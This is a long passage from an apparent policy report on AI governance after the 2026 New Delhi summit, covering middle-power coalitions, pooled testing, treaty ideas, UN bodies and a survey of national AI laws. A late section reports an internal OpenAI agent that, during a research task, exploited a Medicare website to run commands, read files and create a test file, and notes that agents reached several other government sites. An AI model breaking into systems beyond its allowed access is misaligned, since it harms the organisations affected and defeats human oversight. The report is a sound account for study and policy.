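China endorsed the declaration but was barely present at the summit. One participant said that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent" because of the New Year holiday, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By contrast, China had sent a vice-premier to the Paris summit. The declaration's wording suited Beijing for some of the same reasons as the Paris statement. China gained less on the UN's role, which governments had mentioned prominently in Paris but left out in New Delhi. By then China was also promoting its own world AI organisation, so it did not depend on the summits to advance its ideas.

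The New Delhi declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that both the American and Chinese governments endorsed. This is a limited achievement, because both had accepted much stronger wording in 2023.

### Whether India gave up content for consensus

Singh and colleagues argue that the summit succeeded because a country of the Global South set the terms for a major discussion of technology, and governments with very different approaches accepted them. The endorsements from the United States, China and Britain support this, as does the number of African and Latin American countries that endorsed the declaration. India also attracted money. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them. His timetable looks optimistic, because one of those pledges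 is spread over seven years and the other runs until 2035.

Critics focused on what the declaration would require anyone to do. Amnesty International said that the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop harmful uses of AI such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told TIME that full global agreement on how to govern AI was still a long way off.

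The declaration is clearly weaker than the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but it is harder to show that India weakened it to win endorsements. Strong wording does not always prevent agreement between rivals. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The American government had changed since then, though, and Kratsios's hostility to talk of risk suggests that the United States would not have endorsed a declaration that repeated the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm in 2026. It might still have accepted a modest line on testing, since the American institute still tests models for national security risks and the American delegation was itself promoting standards for agents.

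There is also little sign that India wanted such a line. It had put innovation ahead of restraint at home and had given the safety working group no task involving unreleased models. On frontier risk, the declaration probably reflects India's own preferences as much as concessions made to win American or Chinese support.

The charge is stronger on access, which India did want. The countries recognised that AI resources should be affordable, but they only took note of the Charter, and fewer than a third of those that endorsed the declaration also endorsed the Charter. The Global Partnership's members had been more specific in 2023, and the Paris summit had at least raised money for public-interest AI. The promises on access were weaker in New Delhi, even though far more governments attended and India was in charge of the text.

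## Proposals for joint action by middle powers and the evidence on their influence

The summits gave India and the other middle powers no right to examine a frontier model before its release. In 2025 and 2026 politicians and researchers suggested that these states could gain influence by acting together, using their markets, money, testers or treaties. Sceptics answered that none of this would change how American or Chinese companies build their models.

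### Carney's speech and Canada's position

On 20 January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order had ruptured. Carney (2026), in *The Old Order is Not Coming Back*, said that middle powers "aren't powerless" and could build a new order around values such as human rights and sovereignty. He warned that they had to act together because "if they are not at the table, they're on the menu".

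Carney devoted one sentence to cooperation on AI. Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026* quotes him saying that Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the companies with the largest data centres. He was more specific about critical minerals, for which Canada was forming buyers' clubs with its G7 partners, but he did not suggest one for AI. It was also unclear whether India would count as like-minded, since Rishi Sunak had used the same term for the governments at Bletchley's testing session, and India was not among them.

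Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called Carney's speech the best account so far by a Western leader of how middle powers could respond to Donald Trump, but said it needed more realism and honesty.

Canada's AI policy has been cautious. According to Schwab and colleagues, its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the country's safety institute but does not require developers to have their models evaluated. A Canadian expert they interviewed did not expect a general AI law, because the government prioritizes commercial uses. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

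In June 2026, experts at a discussion in Canada called for a middle-power coalition on AI safety. One said that "we don't have the right chips right now", apparently meaning bargaining chips, and that a coalition could supply them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a coalition led by the United States at the G7 summit in France that same week. Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one.

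That differs greatly from his Davos speech, though there is a practical case for it. A week earlier, the American government had halted the release of an Anthropic model, which no middle power could have done. But an American-led coalition would leave Canada dependent on the "hegemon" it had hoped not to rely on.

### Market access conditional on safety tests

Several governments could agree on safety tests and refuse to buy a frontier model, or allow its sale in their countries, until its developer had passed them. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI policy writer C. Hodes, who argues that when several sizeable economies ask for the same things, they change developers' incentives wherever the developers are based. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, speakers at a New Delhi summit session also named market leverage as a tool for countries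 such as Singapore and Malaysia.

The coalition would control government contracts, permission to sell, and the rules for supervised businesses such as banks. Government buying is the easiest place to start because changing its rules may not need a new law. Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires officials to complete check sheets and to verify a system before its release and after a major update. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, but a dozen countries using the same check sheet would together be a much larger customer than Japan alone.

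The coalition could base its tests on an existing proposal. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for independent testing of models above a computing threshold. Governments could block or reverse a model's release if assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If India asked for these conditions, Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse, since its own chief executive had recommended them.

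If India alone made the demand, a developer could delay its Indian launch and wait for the government to give in. Refusing a joint demand from India, the EU, Japan and Brazil would be much more expensive, because the developer would lose paying customers and public contracts in all of those markets.

Even then, the company might comply without making its model any safer. Christoph, an analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, contrasts AI with data protection. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to satisfy European privacy law, they had no reason to keep a weaker version for everyone else. An AI company, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans, because writing extra documents costs little compared with training a model. M. V. Iradukunda, who writes on AI safety in the Global South, disagrees, pointing out that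 the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code would find it cheaper to use them worldwide than to make a separate model for each market.

Both can be right about different rules. A requirement to file a risk report changes only the developer's paperwork, but a limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen could force the developer to change the model. A coalition that wanted to influence development would need a limit of this kind, and its members would have to agree on it.

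The proposal has two further weaknesses. In Paris, JD Vance warned governments against putting pressure on American technology companies, and India has since told Washington that it will put growth ahead of restriction. A ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. If India kept out a model that is good at finding software flaws, Indian banks could not use it to repair their systems, but criminals abroad could still use it to attack them. The threat of a ban is therefore most credible for models that a country can manage without, which are rarely the most capable ones.

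### Shared computing and a jointly built model

Some proposals would have middle powers build their own frontier model. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that they now mostly choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. For a country such as Sweden, according to an analysis from Uppsala University (2026), this means that the strongest cyber capability available to Europe comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government grants and can revoke.

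Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls the potential partners "bridge powers". They would share the computing for pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. They would also pool specialist data, persuade leading researchers to come home, and sell to industries that need reliable AI under their own control. Discussing a similar plan in an interview with Tom Reed, the policy analyst Anton Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years.

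That works out at $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest a combined $700 billion or more in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The coalition would spend less than a fifth of that, but close to the average of about $140 billion for each company. The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers.

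Raising the money would be much harder than this makes it sound. Ten countries sharing the cost equally would each pay $12.5 billion a year, about fifty times the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Current AI, the largest fund to come out of the summits, began with $400 million, enough to fund the joint project for little more than a day. Brookings concludes that no coalition can match American spending and suggests concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control and security matter more than price.

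A coalition of middle powers that built its own model would not need American developers to agree to anything. Those developers would lose some customers, and a government with an alternative model could more credibly threaten to exclude American ones. The coalition would also fully control its model, including when to test it and whether to release it. But it would add another competitor to the race, and its members might become as reluctant as the Americans to let outsiders inspect their work.

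The project could fail if its members disagree about where to put the data centres, who may copy the finished model, or what to do when a member stops paying. It would also probably need American-designed chips, which the US government could withhold. Buying "sovereign" systems from American companies would avoid these disputes but leave the buyers dependent on the United States. The Balanced Economy Project's *India's AI Summit* calls such deals "sovereign washing", because they appear to build national capability while the large technology companies keep much of the value.

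### Pooled testing capacity

Sharing testers is much cheaper, and governments have already begun to do it. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that the UK would work on AI security with "other middle powers", giving France, Germany and Canada as examples, but not India. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries became interested after Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses.

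If institutes pooled their resources, one might supply a secure room and computing power while others sent specialists in biology, hacking or particular languages. All the members would receive the test results. The ASEAN AI Safety Network could do this in South-East Asia. India could contribute testers who speak Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and in return might learn about a model months before Indian banks began using it.

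The coalition would control its own expertise and what it published, but not the models. A developer that refused testing would give up free expert scrutiny and a government's good opinion, which may matter to a company that sells to ministries. It would not lose the right to sell unless members combined testing with conditions on market access. The developer's own government might also object to giving a foreign team details of a dangerous capability.

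According to BetaKit, a policy advocate said at the Canadian discussion that staff at frontier developers doubted that the American government was "a reliable, good-faith actor" and wanted help from middle powers. The advocate was speaking anonymously about private conversations, so this is weak evidence about what the companies themselves would allow.

Countries without a strong institute could instead use the EU's powers. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda suggests that a country keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the EU code's categories, and share it with the European AI Office. If several Indian hospitals reported the same dangerous fault, the Office could question the developer and even order the model off the European market. Indians would benefit only if the company fixed the model for everyone. Iradukunda also warns that the richer partner in such arrangements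 tends to set the agenda and the methods.

### A treaty without the United States and China

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the most ambitious proposal, an international agreement that middle powers would start by themselves. It would aim to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The paper argues that a middle power allied to a superpower can only hope that its ally will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive lead, and has little or no control over whether the superpower avoids a catastrophe. It concludes that most middle powers would be better off working together to prevent superintelligence.

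*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead, check each other's compliance and be the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states might join later. With few decision-makers, the agreement should be quicker to adapt, and both countries' cooperation is essential. A state such as India would have much less influence over these terms than over a treaty it had helped to found.

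Members of a middle-power treaty could ban superintelligence research on their own territory immediately, and they would lose little by doing so because they host no frontier developer. To affect American companies, they would need to control something those companies cannot do without. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are in the strongest position because they make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, respectively.

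Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* proposes that middle powers use their economic leverage to obtain frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If the United States refused and China did not, the essay suggests, middle powers would have little reason to keep sending chips to the United States. The threat to withhold chips could also support a treaty. Losing its chip supply would hurt a developer more than losing a few foreign markets, because it would have trouble training its next model.

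Carrying out the threat would be extremely risky. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and a break with Washington could leave them exposed to China. India has less to withhold, since it imports its advanced processors and has joined the American-led Pax Silica group.

Governments have so far agreed on one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it, but none was from Africa or South Asia. Schwab and colleagues found that the treaty creates no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. A treaty to stop superintelligence would have to go much further and would have less support from the countries that matter most.

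### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht thinks that much of this effort is going into the wrong problem. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges people who work on AI safety to turn from global governance to countries' national interests. Schwab and colleagues set out his reasons:

- The EU's AI law was the main attempt to regulate frontier developers from outside, and it has faltered. Governments have repeatedly delayed parts of it, and enforcing it against American companies is politically difficult.
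- International agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.
- Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad when few politicians elsewhere were paying attention. AI now has the attention of presidents.
- Countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption from AI while receiving few of the gains, so their bargaining position is getting worse.

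Leicht concludes that middle powers should govern how people use AI at home, since trying to constrain its development from abroad was never very effective and has become counterproductive. *What AI Summits Are For*, published just before the New Delhi summit, predicted that governance of the technology itself would happen in the United States and China, "unaffected by the rest of the world". Leicht thought summits were still useful for sharing information and arranging deals.

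He sympathises with Carney's wish for more independence but sees a danger in applying it to AI. Carney was describing a world with many centres of power, whereas one or two countries build all the frontier models. A middle power that turned away from them might discover too late that it had cut itself off from the technology.

His alternative is for countries to become very good at using AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. To secure access, they could side with one of the two great powers, deal with both, or attempt a costly programme of their own. Leicht and Ball also advise them to keep a part of the supply chain that others need. India's public-service projects, its own models and its membership of Pax Silica already fit much of this advice.

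The argument about Washington is persuasive, because Kratsios's speech in New Delhi and Vance's in Paris leave little doubt that the Trump administration would resist foreign control. Leicht does support at least one joint project, his $500 billion plan, although it fits awkwardly with his warning about going it alone.

His advice leaves a large gap on safety. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model that can generate sexual images of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety measures determines whether the model can do this, and if it can, people can produce the images wherever it is available. Indian police can prosecute a user in Delhi but cannot prevent users abroad from making images of Indian children. The same applies to hacking and biological weapons. Becoming better at using AI does not solve this problem.

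Access to a model also doesn't give a country any influence over how safe it is. The Uppsala University analysis therefore treats dependence and safety as separate concerns. A country that depends on one American supplier may be less willing to ask it difficult questions.

In a more direct reply, Hodes agrees that the obstacles to coordination are structural but expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become shared assessments and then market expectations that work much like regulation. There are some signs of this in the institutes' shared methods. But as far as the public record shows, no company has yet had to change a frontier model because of those methods, so this convergence is still more a possibility than an established pattern.

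### The argument that coordination needs a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, agree with Leicht about the great powers but draw a different lesson. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Middle powers are less willing to accept strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. The researchers think better-designed summits will not solve any of these problems.

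They think a crisis might push governments to cooperate, such as a financial crash caused by AI failures, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target, or a model that escapes human control. Governments would then have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and doing nothing would become a worse option than cooperating.

Chatham House's historical examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. After the WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which attackers locked computers around the world and demanded payment, governments strengthened their cyber agencies. Chatham House treats COVID-19 as a warning because the global response was disjointed, and it accepts that crises "guarantee neither progress on governance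 nor good practice".

These cases all begin with a crisis, so they show that governments can act after a disaster, but not that they need one to act. The EU passed a binding AI law before any AI catastrophe, but it already had courts and a parliament, and India has no similar union to join.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that countries which are unprepared or excluded when a crisis comes will have the new rules imposed on them. They therefore want governments to draft treaties before a crisis, agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and give their safety institutes a formal role in an emergency. They also want technical means of shutting down a model or distributing a repair quickly. Some of this could be done through existing bodies. Chatham House, for instance, suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. India is already a member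 of that board, so it would not need to seek admission.

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, argues that governments can already use public worry about AI to build institutions, and that this worry could fade if they do not. Panellists at the New Delhi session thought governments had 12 to 24 months before models became too advanced for existing tests and controls.

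Both sides want institutions in place before a disaster, so they disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ over whether governments will accept binding limits without a disaster, which the AI incidents of 2026 have begun to test. The practical advice for a middle power is similar under both views, and preparing costs far less than building a frontier model.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

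In a working paper published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined what middle powers have done, while most of this debate is about what they might do. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and bills in nineteen countries and territories and in the European Union. They used an AI model to help find and classify passages, checked its output against the originals, and asked outside experts to review the results for each jurisdiction.

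The researchers looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, if EU law counts for France and Germany. But only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, were legally binding. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

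India is in the sample. The table compares it with four others.

| Country | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions | Whom the binding rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 | Those covered by online safety and criminal law, but not model developers as such |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | Online intermediaries, such as social media platforms |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
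| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | Nobody |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 | Nobody |

India has provisions in all four areas, though only one on assessing large-scale risks. Its binding rule, from February 2026, requires platforms to report material connected with certain crimes and removes their legal protection if they fail to act. The rule is close to what Rajeev Chandrasekhar asked for at Bletchley, but it does not affect how companies train frontier models.

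India's voluntary provisions are more varied. Its 2025 guidelines say that a person should approve critical actions by autonomous systems, and a central bank committee has proposed that financial companies hire independent auditors and let testers attack their AI systems. India also has five provisions on reporting incidents, as many as the EU and more than any other jurisdiction in the sample, but none requires a model developer to report anything. The government chose not to punish those who report to its planned national incident database, hoping to encourage more reports.

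The gap between activity and power is clearest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, of which 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves and only six are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings also treat Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as applying to the company that built the model. Either way, at most two of the twenty have such a duty.

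Rules on dangerous capabilities are even rarer. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how someone uses AI and 24 concern what a system can do. None takes effect at a specified level of capability, so the prohibitions do not include the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

The researchers chose the study's jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe all middle powers. They based their categories partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. They left out military and national security rules, companies' voluntary promises, and policies for sharing AI's benefits, which India cares about most. They recorded what the documents require, not whether anyone obeys. An expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding provisions may have more control than the table suggests.

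Leicht could cite these results in support of his argument. Most of the rules already concern banks, platforms, government offices and other users of AI, so middle powers have largely made the change he recommends. Outside the EU and South Korea, hardly any of them have tried to constrain frontier developers, so the study does not show that such attempts fail. It also provides little evidence about what would happen if several large markets made the same demand together.

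Supporters of joint action can use the finding that eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office can act on the results. A government could change that without waiting for the United States or China to act, or for a crisis. India's parliament could, for example, let regulators stop banks and hospitals from using a model that the national institute had found unsafe. The institute could begin by evaluating models already on sale in India.

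## The UN, US-China talks and plans for Geneva after New Delhi

The New Delhi summit closed in February 2026, sixteen months before the next one was due. Since then, much of the diplomacy on frontier AI has taken place at the United Nations, in a new organisation founded by China, and in talks between the United States and China. In June an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of this in September and began planning binding rules for developers, which no summit had produced.

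### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN now has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The General Assembly established the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, and its terms of reference date from August 2025. The resolution followed up the Global Digital Compact, which leaders adopted in September 2024. The Dialogue's co-chairs held one of their consultations alongside the New Delhi summit, according to Prokerala's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

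The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. About 118 countries had taken part in New Delhi. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. *India's Opening*, an NDTV opinion article, describes this as a deliberate choice of small states over AI superpowers, and compares the Dialogue to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy that takes no binding decisions. Governments can use the Dialogue to persuade one another, but it has no power over AI developers.

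The agenda covered AI's social and economic effects, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights, and safe and trustworthy AI. It included safety even though governments had left the word out of the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier.

In Geneva, the panel presented its first annual report, on AI's emerging opportunities and risks. In September it released a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general encouraged outside experts, including people at frontier developers and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. The panel will probably need their help, because developers hold most of the evidence about unreleased models. The International AI Safety Report is also limited by its reliance on developers for this evidence.

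The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 submissions before the session. Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity building above safety, according to the NDTV article. The ranking supports India's claim that many states share its priorities. Those governments may still care about safety, since a ministry with nobody who can interpret a safety test has good reason to ask for training first.

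### What governments said in Geneva

India sent Kirti Vardhan Singh, minister of state for external affairs. He said AI governance should rest on "preserving human oversight, upholding human rights, and preventing its misuse", as quoted in Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue*. He added that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. The declaration India published there mentions neither human rights nor human oversight, though they may have come up in the summit's sessions.

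Most of his speech was about access. He said that countries of the Global South could not participate meaningfully in AI governance until the world closed "the glaring capacity gaps that exist today". He also presented India's guidelines as a way to spread the benefits of AI without stifling innovation. News reports of the speech do not mention any request for joint testing, risk thresholds or the results of developers' safety tests.

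Singh called the UN the appropriate place to reach consensus on AI governance, as NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue* reports. India had taken this position with the other BRICS leaders in 2025, but not in the New Delhi Declaration. He also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although governments had designed it to make no binding decisions.

The NDTV article defends India's emphasis on development, arguing that India can speak as both a consumer and a producer of AI. It says national computing capacity is growing towards 60,000 GPUs and cites public service uses of AI such as MuleHunter.AI, which flags bank accounts that criminals may be using to move stolen money. The article is less reliable on the history of the summits, as it describes the Paris meeting as fixated on catastrophic risk, but the Paris statement names no such risk.

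Switzerland's Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. He wanted AI governance to be based on human rights and to give companies, researchers and campaigners a real part in it. He said the UN should set an example in its own use of AI. He warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These threats come mostly from governments and political groups using AI, whereas ministers in Seoul had described weapons and loss of control.

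According to the NDTV article, the United States has largely stepped back from multilateral AI diplomacy and prefers groups that it leads, while China treats the UN as the only universal venue and offers developing countries cheap models and infrastructure. The US position fits Michael Kratsios's rejection of global governance in New Delhi. The UN is a difficult venue for middle powers because the United States, which has legal authority over most frontier developers, has the least interest in strengthening it.

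### Who joined China's organisation

China also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a ceremony that António Guterres attended. The organisation will be independent of the UN but will follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

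The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos are among the Asian members. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The choice of minister suggests that Indonesia was interested in trade and investment as well as governance.

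Brazil and Indonesia matter most for the summit series because both were at Bletchley and helped to prepare the New Delhi summit. Their membership shows that middle powers involved in the summits were also willing to join a body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states joined, less than a third of the number that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but joining an organisation is a larger commitment than endorsing a declaration.

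News reports do not name India among the founders, and its membership would have been major news. It had good reasons to stay out. It competes with China to speak for developing countries, it had joined the American-led Pax Silica group in February, and its rival Pakistan was a founding member. The NDTV article describes India as hedging between the two powers, noting that it began a three-way project with Italy and Kenya around the time it joined Pax Silica.

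The organisation's members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims would not require China to let Brazilian or Indonesian officials examine an unreleased Chinese model. But the organisation could be useful to countries that rely on Chinese models if its members share information about those models' faults.

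### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In July 2026 American developers began to disclose that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. One of these organisations was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

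The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of a public model, had the ordinary task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found that it could run commands on the server of a Medicare statistics website through the public page, without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

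The account of the breach and most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security staff have recorded the incident by this date |
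| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and reporting rules |

(Some reports date the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the previous day in the United States.)

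Australia therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. In early September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had travelled to California and met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to discuss working together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports the trip, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

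The Australian government was also slow. News of the breach reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A law requiring developers to report incidents would be of limited use if staff checked the inbox for reports once a day.

Australia was one of the best-connected middle powers in AI safety, but its membership in the network of safety institutes did not oblige OpenAI to tell it anything. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. India has fewer such connections and would be in no better position.

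The case also shows a limit of Anton Leicht's advice to govern only how people use AI at home. OpenAI had not released this model and nobody in Australia was using it, so a rule for Australian hospitals or banks that buy AI would not have applied. Better website security might have stopped the agent, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon recommended that Australian organisations invest in it. But the harm began with how an American company supervised its agent in training.

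### The parliamentary hearing

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, and Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came from the United States in his place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had waited to report the breach because it wanted more facts first, and had learned that it was better to report even partial information. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

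Australian members of parliament learned more from Kwon than their government had from the summits. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He promised that the company would notify affected organisations immediately in future, check past tests back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training.

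OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 GPUs to process 50 petabytes of data. That is almost a fifth of the number of GPUs in India's national pool at the time of the New Delhi summit, though the types of chip may differ. Few middle powers could carry out such a review themselves, even if OpenAI gave them the data. Most would instead have to check how the company did it and test samples of the results.

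Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. Their support makes a reporting law easier to pass, but reporting is one of the less demanding duties a government could impose on them.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that evaluators should examine the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes its task. The Medicare agent was looking for information about medical spending and found some, so a test that scored only the answer could have counted the break-in as a success.

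### Australia's plan for a regulator

The Australian government had ordered a rapid review in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He also promised a regulator that would carry out independent evaluations, impose significant penalties and oversee security controls while companies develop and deploy AI. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

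The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report. Because the rules would apply to companies, they could cover models that have not yet been released. If OpenAI wanted to keep selling ChatGPT in Australia, it might have to report what an internal agent had done during training, which a rule covering only products on sale would not require.

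The announcement went further than the recommendations the government had published. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Others include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the document creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government did not publish the review's findings. Services Australia, the agency that had missed the breach, was among the bodies that worked on the review.

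If parliament passes a strong law, Australia will have binding rules with inspection, the strongest form of oversight. The law would also show whether one medium-sized market can make American companies accept such oversight, despite the Trump administration's warnings to other governments.

Australia also wants investment from these companies. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the government hopes to attract more. OpenAI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Australia, but ministers also have a reason to soften the bill. Despite pressure, they have already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when the companies train models.

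Albanese made his announcement two months after OpenAI's email. This gives some support to Chatham House's argument that governments need a crisis before they accept strong rules, though the breach was far from a catastrophe and probably strengthened the case for a policy the government was already considering.

### The call for control of frontier AI

Australia also asked for action abroad. On 21 September Albanese and other leaders at the UN endorsed a statement started by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. Three days later he told the General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable and that countries should shape AI "rather than be passively shaped by it".

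The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), opens with the benefits of AI and then warns that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes what the leaders asked for:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
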